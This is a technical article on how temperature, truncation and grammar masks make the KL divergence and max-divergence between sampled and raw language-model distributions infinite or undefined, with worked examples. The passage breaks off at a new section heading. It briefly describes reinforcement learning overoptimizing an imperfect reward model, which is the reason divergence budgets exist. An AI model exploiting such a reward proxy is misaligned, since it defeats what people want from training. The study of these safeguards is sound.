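# Infinite and undefined divergence when language models are sampled with truncation, temperature or grammar constraints

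## How decoders change a model's output distribution, and how divergence is measured

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a separate program, the decoder, picks one. Decoders commonly adjust the model's probabilities first, by sharpening or flattening them, dropping unlikely tokens, or forbidding tokens that would break a required format such as JSON.

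These adjustments matter to AI safety because researchers often limit how far a trained system may move from a base model, measured as a divergence between their output distributions. The usual divergences divide one probability by another. When a decoder sets some probabilities to zero, this division can fail, and the divergence can be infinite or undefined even if the two systems behave almost alike.

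### From logits to whole outputs

At each step the network produces one real number per token v, the logit ℓ(v). The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), summing over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, might give them logits of 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

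Softmax gives every token some probability because an exponential is never zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this includes tokens that are not realistic continuations. The raw distribution is the full softmax output at temperature 1, with no tokens removed. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero, so the raw distribution's support is every sequence that can be built from the vocabulary.

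The probability of a whole output y is the product of its token probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

The last factor belongs to a special end-of-string token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) treats a language model as a distribution over complete strings and requires this token, because without it the probabilities of all finite strings could not sum to one. If the four probabilities above stayed the same at every step (in a real model they shift with the context), the first two factors of an output that starts with A and then B would multiply to 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. A single zero factor makes the whole product zero, so a decoder that forbids one token at one point removes every output that has that token there.

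### What decoders do to the probabilities

The case for changing a model's output distribution comes largely from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. When they sampled from the unmodified distribution of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the text became incoherent. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but with too much probability in total. Searching for the most probable text instead produced repetitive loops.

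The mildest adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(ℓ(v)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)/T).

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. All four tokens keep some probability at any temperature above zero.

Truncation goes further and removes tokens. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, write the common truncation methods in one template. A rule selects a set S of tokens to keep. The kept mass Z is the sum of their raw probabilities, and the decoder then draws from

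q(v) = p(v)/Z if v is in S, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

(If the rule leaves one token or none, their template simply takes the most likely token.) The methods differ only in S:

- Top-k sampling: S = the k tokens with the largest p(v).
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p: S = the smallest set for which Σ p(v) ≥ t, where t is the threshold that users know as "p".
- Min-p sampling: S = all v with p(v) ≥ b × max p(w), where b is a fraction between 0 and 1.

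A grammar mask fits the same template, but its rule for choosing S doesn't use probability. S contains every token v for which the text so far, followed by v, can still be extended into a valid output. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) express this token masking as adding 0 to the logit of each allowed token and −∞ to the logit of each forbidden one. The softmax then renormalizes the distribution. The table applies each method to the four tokens.

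| Decoder | Kept mass Z | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (raw distribution) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-2 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, t = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Min-p, b = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Mask that allows B and D | 0.35 | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 |

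The sampled distribution is the one tokens are drawn from after temperature, truncation and masks are applied. The raw probability it keeps, Z, depends on the method. Nucleus sampling keeps Z at or above its threshold by construction, whereas under top-k, as Holtzman and colleagues note, Z can vary widely from one step to the next. A grammar mask can remove the model's most probable token, as in the last row, and Z may then be very small. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee from such a mask to what the decoder can emit, excluding the model's preferences and whether the output ever finishes. Masking token by token also generally gives a different distribution from conditioning the model on the whole output being valid.

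Decoders often combine these steps, and the order matters. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, the paper that proposed min-p, apply the threshold after temperature. One of their prompts ends just before the word "light" in a sentence about rainbows, and the model gives that word 98.3%. Temperature 3 brings it down to 34.4%. Min-p then discards all but two of the listed candidates, and "sunlight", to which the model gave 1.3%, ends up at 19.1%. (The fractions they recommend for general use, 0.05 to 0.1, would keep all four tokens in the table.)

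Temperature can also change the support indirectly. In the four-token example, a nucleus with t = 0.9 excludes D at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the first three tokens have a total probability of 0.88, so the nucleus includes D as well. Temperature doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because it never changes their ranking.

### KL divergence and max-divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

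KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)), summing over all outputs y.

KL(P‖Q) is the average log ratio of the probability under P to the probability under Q, weighted by P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets KL(P‖Q) as the amount of evidence for P that an observer can expect to collect when P produced some behaviour but the observer doesn't know whether P or Q did.

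By convention, a term with P(y) = 0 counts as zero, because x ln x approaches zero as x does. If P(y) is positive and Q(y) = 0, the ratio is treated as infinite, which makes the whole sum infinite. This fits the reading of divergence as evidence, since a single output that Q could never produce proves that the sample didn't come from Q. Because the two conventions treat P and Q differently, KL(P‖Q) can be finite while KL(Q‖P) is infinite, or the reverse.

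Max-divergence keeps the log ratio and drops the averaging:

D∞(P‖Q) = ln max P(y)/Q(y), taking the maximum over outputs that P can produce.

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, place KL and max-divergence (D∞) in one family, where KL has order 1 and max-divergence has order infinity. The value never falls as the order rises, so D∞ is at least as large as KL. Statisticians also know D∞ as the worst-case regret of coding with Q instead of P.

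If the max-divergence D∞(P‖Q) is at most 0.1, no output is more than e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely under P as under Q. If KL(P‖Q) is at most 0.1, the log ratio is at most 0.1 on average under P, but it can be much higher for a particular output if that output is rare enough under P. In the table, the distribution at temperature 2 has a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats from the raw distribution, yet token D is 2.4 times as likely, which puts the max-divergence at 0.87.

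For top-2 sampling the two numbers coincide. Both surviving tokens grow by the same factor, 1/0.8 = 1.25, so

KL(top-2‖raw) = 0.625 × ln(0.625/0.50) + 0.375 × ln(0.375/0.30) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 nats,

and the largest log ratio is 0.22 as well. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that this holds whenever one distribution is another one conditioned on a set. In the other direction, KL(raw‖top-2) contains the term 0.15 × ln(0.15/0) for token C and is infinite. So is the max-divergence.

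A program can return a finite number by mistake when the divergence is infinite. If it computes KL(raw‖top-2) but skips the tokens where the top-2 distribution is zero, it returns 0.8 × ln 0.8, about −0.18 nats, even though KL divergence is never negative. Sampling can also hide the problem. Between real language models the sum runs over infinitely many strings, so practitioners draw outputs from P and average the log ratio. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, analyse estimators of this kind and assume throughout that the true divergence is finite. Truncation can break that assumption. If the outputs that Q cannot produce have a combined probability of one in a thousand under P, then a thousand draws will miss all of them 37% of the time, and the estimate will be finite although the true divergence is infinite.

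### Why anyone sets a divergence budget

Developers usually have a fair idea of how a base model behaves. Further training by reinforcement learning pushes the system towards outputs that score well on a reward model, and the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Cohen and colleagues describe the common safeguard: keep the new system close to a policy that its designers trust, so that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the trusted policy stay unlikely. (How much a budget really guarantees about rare outcomes is a harder matter.)

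Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the safeguard as an optimization problem. The trained system maximizes its expected score on the reward model while KL(trained‖base), averaged over prompts, stays at or below K. This limit, the divergence budget, caps how hard training can optimize. The evidence for the safeguard goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and tracked its score as the KL distance grew. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold reward first rises like the square root of K, then falls beyond some point.

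Developers often subtract a penalty, β × KL(trained‖base), from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they frequently adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. This is close to setting a budget for the divergence. The 2022 scaling-law experiments give some reason to care more about the KL distance than about the penalty. The gold score depended only on the distance a run had reached, and a stronger penalty acted like stopping earlier, although the researchers saw signs that this result was sensitive to training settings.

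Decoding can also add to this distance. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, and ln 300,000 is about 12.6. Their formula also discounts comparisons that are irrelevant to a given prompt, which can only lower the figure, so the budget for an entire response is on the order of ten nats. A decoder that added 0.22 nats at every token, as top-2 does in the example, would reach 12.6 nats in fewer than sixty tokens, even if training added nothing. Top-2 removes a lot of probability from a distribution this flat, and most decoders would add much less per token, but responses also run to far more than sixty tokens.

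### One base model, two distributions

A divergence budget is measured from a reference distribution, but "the base model" can refer to two different distributions. One is the raw distribution defined by the softmax. The other is the distribution after the decoder has modified it, which is what people saw when they used the model and came to trust it. When the decoder truncates or masks tokens, the two distributions have different supports.

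Some experiments avoid the issue, such as that of Aouad and colleagues, who drew their 600 responses per prompt from the reference model at temperature 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged. The issue does arise in *GrammarRL* (2026), a method for training models to write under a formal grammar. The trained policy generates its candidates through a grammar mask, while the reference for the KL term is a frozen pretrained model. The mask gives probability zero to outputs that the raw pretrained model can produce, so the KL term depends on whether the reference is masked too.

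In the four-token example, suppose training yields a system with probabilities 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 and 0. Its KL divergence from the raw base is 0.16 nats, less than that of the base's own top-2 sampler. But its divergence from the top-2 version of the base is infinite, because the new system produces C one time in fifty and the top-2 version never does.

A policy that is close to one version of the base is also not necessarily close to the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and that a proposed policy and a trusted policy can both be arbitrarily close to the same base while the proposed policy is infinitely far from the trusted one. In their proof, the base takes some action with a small probability, the proposed policy copies the base exactly, and the trusted policy never takes that action. If the probability is 1%, the divergence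 of the trusted policy from the base is 0.01 nats, but the divergence of the proposed policy from the trusted one is infinite. The trusted policy here is the base with its tail cut off, and a truncating decoder changes a raw distribution in the same way. Anyone who sets a divergence budget therefore has to say which version of the base it is measured from.

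## When each decoder makes the divergence infinite, unbounded or undefined

If a base model has had no further training, any divergence between its raw distribution and its output distribution under a decoder comes from decoding alone. The size of the divergence depends on the decoder and the direction of measurement, and it can grow without limit as outputs get longer.

### Truncation and masks

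In the top-2 example, KL divergence and max-divergence coincided because both surviving tokens grew by the same factor. With any truncation or mask this factor, q(v)/p(v), is 1/Z, so for the sampled distribution q and the raw distribution p

KL(q‖p) = D∞(q‖p) = −ln Z.

In the other direction, KL(p‖q) and D∞(p‖q) are both infinite, as they were for top-2, even if the decoder removes very little probability. If a nucleus leaves out a single token with a probability of one in a million, KL(q‖p) is about 0.000001 nats, while KL(p‖q) is infinite.

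The same algebra covers any system that stays within the kept set S. Let r be the next-token distribution of such a system. Because p(v) = Z × q(v) on S, Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, can rewrite its divergence from the raw model as

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(v) ln( r(v) / (Z × q(v)) ) = KL(r‖q) − ln Z.

KL(r‖q) is never negative and is zero only when r equals q, so renormalizing confines a model to S with the least divergence from the raw model. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) proves the same result for a teacher model restricted to tokens that its student already supports. *Expanding the Decision Space of Pretrained Models through Structured Re-Decoding* (2026) shows that the smallest divergence budget a policy on the allowed set can meet is −ln of the reference mass on that set. In the four-token example, a system that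 produces only A and B is at least 0.22 nats from the raw model at every step, so training cannot bring it under a limit of 0.2.

How large −ln Z can get depends on the rule for choosing S. Let M be the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

- Nucleus sampling keeps at least its threshold t, so the divergence is at most −ln t, or 0.05 nats for t = 0.95.
- The k most probable tokens hold at least k/M of the probability, so top-k costs at most ln(M/k). For k = 50 and M = 50,000 this is 6.9 nats.
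- Min-p keeps the most probable token and removes only tokens with less than b times its probability. Z is then above 1/(1 + (M − 1)b), which limits the divergence to 8.5 nats for b = 0.1 and the same vocabulary.
- A grammar mask ignores probability, so its rule gives no limit.

Only the model's own probabilities limit how large the divergence can get under a grammar mask. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) shows that KL from a reference is at most −ln of the reference's smallest probability, and that a distribution that always picks the reference's least likely option reaches this bound. In the example, a mask that allows only D reaches it, with a KL from the model of ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

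The kept mass is often small in practice, at least at the start of an output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which the model must answer an algebra question as a JSON object with a single field. Only about 1% of the vocabulary was valid at each step. The valid tokens never held more than 0.53 of the raw probability, so each step adds at least 0.63 nats to the divergence. At the first few steps they held almost none, because the model was far more likely to open with a plain sentence than with a brace.

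Standard evaluation uses the direction that becomes infinite. Researchers often score a text generator by KL(human text‖generator) or by perplexity, which is the exponential of the same quantity up to a constant factor. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, point out that top-k and nucleus sampling will probably get an infinitely bad score on both, even though they typically produce better text. They consider this "perhaps too harsh a penalty". The infinite score is mathematically correct, since people do sometimes write words outside the nucleus, but it can't distinguish a good truncated generator from a bad one.

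### Two models, each with its own truncation

Running the trained system and its base through the same decoder to compare them usually makes the problem worse, because each model then has its own kept set, S₁ and S₂. KL(q₁‖q₂) can be finite only if S₁ lies inside S₂ at every point that the first system can reach, a condition called absolute continuity. Both directions can be finite only if the sets are identical. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, notes that absolute continuity can also fail when only one side is truncated, such as when a run samples with top-p below 1 but evaluates the full policy.

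A tiny change in the probabilities can violate the condition. In the example, A, B and C have a total probability of exactly 0.95, so a nucleus with t = 0.95 stops after C. Suppose a second model gives C a probability of 0.1499 and D 0.0501. Its first three tokens total only 0.9499, so its nucleus also includes D. The two raw distributions are about one ten-millionth of a nat apart. After truncation, the divergence of the second model from the first is infinite, while the divergence of the first from the second is only 0.05 nats.

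Top-k sampling makes the divergence infinite when a change in rank changes which k tokens are kept. Two top-k sets always have the same size, so if they differ, each contains a token that the other lacks, and the divergence is infinite in both directions. If the k-th and next tokens are nearly tied, a small change in probability can swap them. Ranks can change even when the model stays the same. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports positions where two software engines with the same weights ranked different tokens first, and *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in one engine and about 0.01 in the other.

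The comparison also has to hold at every prefix. Suppose that at one step in a thousand, independently, the sampled model's nucleus includes a token that the other model's nucleus excludes. An output of 1,000 tokens then has a 63% chance of passing through at least one such step. A single such step at any prefix the sampled model can reach makes the whole divergence infinite, and this is the normal result when two models differ even slightly and truncate separately.

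### Temperature

Temperature keeps every token, so at a single step the ratio of probabilities is always finite. A logit equals ln p(v) plus a constant that all tokens share. Dividing the logits by T therefore raises each probability to the power 1/T before the softmax renormalizes:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T).

Dividing by p(v) gives the ratio that matters for the divergence:

p_T(v)/p(v) = p(v)^(1/T − 1) / Σ p(w)^(1/T).

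The denominator is the same for all tokens, so the numerator determines which token has the largest ratio. Below T = 1 the exponent 1/T − 1 is positive, and the most probable token has the largest ratio. Its new probability can't exceed 1, so

D∞(p_T‖p) ≤ −ln p_max,

where p_max is its raw probability. In the example, T = 0.5 squares the four probabilities to 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365. Token A rises from 0.50 to 0.685, and the max-divergence is ln(0.685/0.50), or 0.31 nats. The ceiling is −ln 0.50, or 0.69.

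Above T = 1 the exponent is negative, so the rarest token has the largest ratio. That token is D, whose ratio at T = 2 gives the 0.87 nats mentioned earlier. The max-divergence has no upper limit here, because for a fixed T and a fixed vocabulary, the ratio's denominator stays between 1 and M^(1 − 1/T) while its numerator grows without limit as the smallest probability, p_min, approaches zero. If D had a raw probability of one in a million and A gained the probability that D lost, sampling at T = 2 would make D about 600 times as likely and raise the max-divergence to 6.4 nats.

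The KL divergence in the same case falls, from 0.06 to 0.03 nats, because D remains rare even after the increase. KL also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on p_min. Solving the formula for p_T for ln p(v) and substituting the result into the definition of KL gives

KL(p_T‖p) = (T − 1) × H(p_T) − T × ln Σ p(w)^(1/T),

where H(p_T), the entropy, is the average of −ln p_T(v) under p_T. Entropy is at most ln M, and for T above 1 the subtracted term is never negative, so KL is at most (T − 1) ln M. With 50,000 tokens and T = 2, the ceiling is 10.8 nats. A high temperature can therefore fit within a KL budget and break a max-divergence budget of the same size by any margin.

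In an actual network p_min can't be arbitrarily small, because the logits have a limited range. Let R be the gap between the largest and smallest logit. For the rarest token, the log ratio is

−(1 − 1/T) × ℓ_min + ln Σ exp(ℓ(w)) − ln Σ exp(ℓ(w)/T).

Each exp(ℓ(w)) in the first sum is at most exp((1 − 1/T) × ℓ_max) times the matching term in the second, so the whole expression is at most (1 − 1/T) × R. In the example, R is 2.30, so the bound at T = 2 is 1.15 nats, and the actual value is 0.87. We can expect R to be finite because layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, bounds the network's internal state and therefore the logits, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) explain in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. The bound can still be loose. With R = 30, it would allow 15 nats for one token at T = 2.

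Applying a temperature of 1/T undoes a temperature of T, so measuring the divergence of the raw distribution from the tempered one swaps the results for low and high temperatures. At T = 0.5, the probability of token D falls from 0.05 to 0.0068, so D∞(p‖p_T) is 1.99 nats, and it would grow without limit as D became rarer. At T = 2, token A has the largest ratio, which can't exceed M because the most probable token always keeps a probability of at least 1/M.

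Truncation after temperature removes the rare tokens that cause the growth above T = 1. If min-p with fraction b follows the temperature step, every surviving token has a raw probability of at least b^T × p_max. Putting this into the ratio gives

D∞(sampled‖raw) ≤ −ln p_max + (T − 1) × ln(1/b).

In the rainbow example of Nguyen and colleagues, with T = 3, the probability of "sunlight" rose from 1.3% to 19.1%, a log ratio of 2.7 nats. Min-p bounds the divergence of the sampled distribution from the raw one, but makes the divergence of the raw distribution from the sampled one infinite.

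### Greedy decoding and whole-sequence temperature

As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token (if there is no tie). The limit is greedy decoding, which always picks that token. This is the same as top-k sampling with k = 1, so Z = p_max, and both divergences from the raw model equal −ln p_max, or 0.69 nats in the example. Both approach this value continuously as the temperature falls. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖p_T), is about 3.4 nats at T = 0.1 and 44 nats at T = 0.01. It grows roughly like 1/T but stays finite at every temperature above zero, and becomes infinite only under greedy decoding.

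Decoders apply temperature one token at a time, and this differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole outputs. Whole-sequence temperature would raise P(y) to the power 1/T and normalize once over all outputs. Token-level temperature normalizes at every step, so the result is

P(y)^(1/T) / (c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × …),

where each c is the sum Σ p(w)^(1/T) at that point in the text. These sums depend on the path, and their product therefore differs from one output to another.

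Suppose a model begins with X, with probability 0.6, or Y, with probability 0.4. X has ten equally likely endings, and Y has practically only one. At T = 0.5, token-level decoding squares the probabilities of X and Y and renormalizes them, so it picks X 69% of the time. Whole-sequence temperature squares the probabilities of complete outputs, ten of 0.06 and one of 0.4, so it picks Y 82% of the time. At zero temperature, the token-level version picks X and produces an output of probability 0.06, while the whole-sequence version produces the most probable output. Finding the most probable output would take an exhaustive search over all sequences, as Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) note in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*.

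Above T = 1, the whole-sequence distribution may not exist. Suppose D is the end-of-string token in the example and the four probabilities stay the same at every step. At T = 2, the weight of an output is the square root of its probability. Since √0.50 + √0.30 + √0.15 is about 1.64, the outputs with n tokens before the end have a combined weight of about 0.22 × 1.64^n. This grows with n, so the total over all lengths is infinite and the weights cannot be normalized. The token-level version avoids this problem because it renormalizes over only four tokens at each step.

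### Accumulation over a whole output

Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for a whole output is the sum of the log ratios at its steps. Under truncation or a mask, step t contributes −ln Z_t whichever token the decoder draws. Writing Q for the decoder's distribution over whole outputs and P for the raw one,

KL(Q‖P) = the average under Q of Σ (−ln Z_t),

D∞(Q‖P) = the largest value of Σ (−ln Z_t) along any output that Q can produce.

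Reddy and colleagues derive the formula for KL and call the total the "projection tax". Le also derives it and adds the condition that both distributions stop by the same rule. Reddy and colleagues also show that decoding multiplies the probability of each valid output by 1/(Z₁ × Z₂ × …), and the formula for max-divergence follows from this. An output with many small kept masses therefore has its probability raised by the largest factor, which is why token masking differs from conditioning the model on a valid output.

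Choi and colleagues observe that common truncation rules never lower the probability of a token they keep, so the running total of the log ratio never falls under these rules. Temperature can lower it. In the example at T = 0.5, each A adds 0.31 nats to an output's log ratio, but each B subtracts 0.20.

A nucleus with t = 0.95 adds at most 0.051 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this can reach 51 nats, which would make the output e^51 times as likely as under the raw model. The total gets that high only if the nucleus removes the full 5% at every step, and it usually removes less because the last token it admits takes the kept probability past 0.95. Removing 1% per step would still add 10 nats, roughly the budget estimated earlier for an entire response.

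With no limit on length, the max-divergence can be infinite even when the divergence at every step is finite. If D is again the end token and a decoder keeps A, B and D at each step, Z is 0.85 and each step adds 0.16 nats. The decoder ends the text with probability 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, at each step, so the average output has 17 tokens and the KL divergence is 2.8 nats. But outputs can be arbitrarily long, so the max-divergence is infinite. Capping the length at L tokens makes it finite, at 0.16 × L nats.

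The total also depends on where the measurement starts. When a grammar allows exactly one token, Z is the raw probability of that token, so forcing a fixed string adds minus the log of the string's probability to the divergence. Le had a decoder force one of two names for the reasoning field of a JSON object, either "steps" or a twelve-word instruction to reason step by step. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the longer name raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. Le counts divergence only after the field name, so his total omits the divergence from forcing the name. For scores between 0 and 1, he bounds the change in average score due to the grammar at √(KL/2). The bound is informative only when the divergence is below 2 nats, and he did not measure whether real outputs stay below that.

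The amount of probability a given grammar removes also depends on the context. Reddy and colleagues let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then generate the JSON object with the draft in the context. The mask is the same, but the valid tokens become more likely, so the mask removes less probability at each step. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. The gain is indirect evidence that accuracy suffers when the mask keeps little probability, although a draft also lets the model reason before it answers.

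### Outputs that never end

All these formulas assume that the output eventually stops, but truncation can prevent that. With D as the end token in the four-token example, the raw model produces 20 tokens on average. Top-2 sampling, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and min-p at 0.2 all remove D at every step, so the text never ends, although endless text has probability zero under the raw model.

Welleck and colleagues prove that any decoder that always excludes the least likely token can produce endless output from a model that would otherwise stop with probability 1. They construct a small recurrent network in which the end token always has a negative logit and every other token a positive one. The network's internal state is bounded, so the end token's probability stays above some constant ξ > 0. Without the decoder's truncation, the probability of getting past t tokens is therefore at most (1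 − ξ)^t, which goes to zero as t grows. But the end token always ranks last, so the decoder always removes it and the output is endless with probability 1.

Different calculations then give different answers for the divergence. Summing over finite outputs gives 0, the value for two identical distributions, because the decoder produces no finite outputs and the sum has no terms. Adding up the divergence at each step gives infinity. If endless texts count as outputs, infinity is correct, because the decoder produces endless text and the raw model gives it probability zero. If only finite texts count, the decoder has no distribution over outputs, and the divergence is undefined. When the decoder produces endless text only some of the time, the sum over finite outputs can be negative.

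Temperature can also give infinite strings positive probability, although it removes no tokens. Meister and colleagues call a model tight if it gives no probability to infinite strings. They show that, unless some step ends the text for certain, tightness requires the probabilities of ending at each step, if the text gets that far, to add up to infinity. For example, a model with one ordinary token that ends at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) is tight, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite. At T = 0.5 the probability of ending becomes 1/(t² + 1), the sum is finite, and 27% of outputs never end. This can't happen in a model with bounded logits at any fixed temperature above zero, because the end token keeps some minimum probability, but truncation can cut that probability to zero.

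The experiments can only show outputs that run past a limit. Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of small recurrent network on Wikipedia text and stopped each output at 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training example. Greedy decoding reached the limit for 12% of prompts with one kind and 1.5% with the other. A nucleus of 0.2 did so for about 0.1% of prompts with either, and sampling from the raw distribution never did. When they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 and decoded greedily, 38% of outputs reached a limit of 500 tokens. Choi and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with a limit of 1,000:

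| Decoder | GPT-2 outputs past 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy | 27% |
| Nucleus, t = 0.2 | 25% |
| Nucleus, t = 0.4 | 14% |
| Top-2 and top-4 | 0% |

A nucleus of 0.2 often contains a single token, so sampling from it is almost greedy. Most users choose much larger nuclei, so these rates overstate the problem for ordinary sampling. Newer models still repeat themselves when decoding is close to greedy. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on competition mathematics, and all of them looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses.

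Welleck and colleagues propose the simplest remedy, which is to add the end token to the kept set at every step. This guarantees that the output ends if the model's internal states are bounded, but the max-divergence can still be infinite, as with the decoder that kept A, B and D. They also redesigned the model so that the probability of ending rises steadily towards 1, but this raised GPT-2's perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3 (lower is better).

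Choi and colleagues require only that the probability of ending at step t stay above a floor of 1 − (1 − ε)^t, so it can rise at the end of a sentence and fall in the middle of the next. They prove that outputs eventually end under greedy, top-k and nucleus decoding, though possibly only after a very long time. With ε = 0.00001, the perplexity was 20.69, against 20.72 for the ordinary model. But the floor at this ε is only 1% after 1,000 tokens, and 23% of greedy outputs still passed the length limit.

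A cap on length prevents endless text. If the cap applies to both distributions, the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. In the example, nucleus sampling at 0.9 always continues to the cap. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, both KL and max-divergence from the raw model are about 51 nats, because the raw model reaches the cap with probability 0.95^1000, or about e^−51.

### Empty token sets and undefined arithmetic

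A decoder can also reach a point where no token is left. An exact grammar mask doesn't cause this alone, provided the vocabulary can spell every valid output, because the mask allows only tokens from which a valid output is still reachable. It can happen when a mask checks less than this, or when a mask is combined with truncation. If top-2 has removed C and D, and the grammar then allows only C and D, the kept mass is zero and the renormalized probabilities are 0/0. If the mask is applied first, it keeps C and D, top-2 keeps both, and the divergence at that step is −ln 0.20, or 1.6 nats.

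A very small Z gives a large divergence, but when Z = 0 the divergence is undefined, because there is no sampled distribution to compare. The decoder then uses whatever fallback the programmer chose. The template of Li and colleagues takes the most likely token, which in this case would break the grammar. *Steer, Don't Tell* addresses the same problem when the teacher gives no probability to any of the student's tokens. It draws one token from the unguided student before it resumes. The fallback is part of the definition of the sampled distribution, so anyone who computes the divergence has to include it.

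Software can produce an undefined value even when the true divergence is finite. A masked token has a log probability of −∞. If both distributions mask it, subtracting one log probability from the other gives −∞ − (−∞), which floating-point arithmetic evaluates as NaN ("not a number"). By convention the token's term counts as zero, but multiplying NaN by the token's zero probability still gives NaN, and so do the sum and any batch average that includes it. A correct program first drops the tokens to which P gives zero probability, then returns infinity if Q gives zero probability to any that remain.

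Some programmers avoid infinities by masking with a large negative number such as −10⁹, but this hides the problem, because the divergence then depends on the number chosen. For the top-2 distribution in the example, KL(raw‖top-2) would be about 0.20 × 10⁹, or 200 million nats.

Rounding can cause the same errors without a mask. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a filter that discards tokens when the KL divergence between two engines is out of bounds. Between 68% and 85% of tokens had a probability above 0.99 on the training engine, and in single precision some of these probabilities rounded to exactly 1, leaving zero for everything else. If both engines gave exactly 1, the program computed 0 × ln(0/0), which is undefined. If only one did, it computed infinity. The filter counted both results as out of bounds, even though the engines gave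 the same probability in the first case. With double precision and the undefined case set to zero, the filter rate was 0.45%.

### Divergence by decoder and direction

In the table, "sampled‖raw" means the divergence of the sampled distribution from the raw one, M is the vocabulary size, and R is the range of the logits. Values are for a single step unless the row gives a length.

| Decoder | Direction | KL divergence | Max-divergence |
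| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation or mask, Z between 0 and 1 | sampled‖raw | −ln Z | −ln Z |
| Truncation or mask, Z between 0 and 1 | raw‖sampled | infinite | infinite |
| Greedy | sampled‖raw | −ln p_max | −ln p_max |
| Greedy | raw‖sampled | infinite | infinite |
| Temperature below 1 | sampled‖raw | at most −ln p_max | at most −ln p_max |
| Temperature below 1 | raw‖sampled | at most (1/T − 1) ln M | no limit as p_min falls; at most (1/T − 1) R |
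| Temperature above 1 | sampled‖raw | at most (T − 1) ln M | no limit as p_min falls; at most (1 − 1/T) R |
| Temperature above 1 | raw‖sampled | at most ln M | at most ln M |
| Two models truncated separately | first‖second | infinite unless S₁ lies inside S₂ | infinite unless S₁ lies inside S₂ |
| Nucleus t, up to L tokens | sampled‖raw | at most −L ln t | at most −L ln t |
| End token always removed, no length limit | sampled‖raw | infinite, or undefined if only finite outputs count | infinite, or undefined if only finite outputs count |
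| No token left (Z = 0), no fallback | either | undefined | undefined |

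## Measuring against the full, untruncated model

Every infinite value in the previous section's table comes from a probability that a decoder set to zero. One way to avoid these values is to compare the trained system's distribution with that of its base model before a decoder modifies either one.

### The case for raw probabilities on both sides

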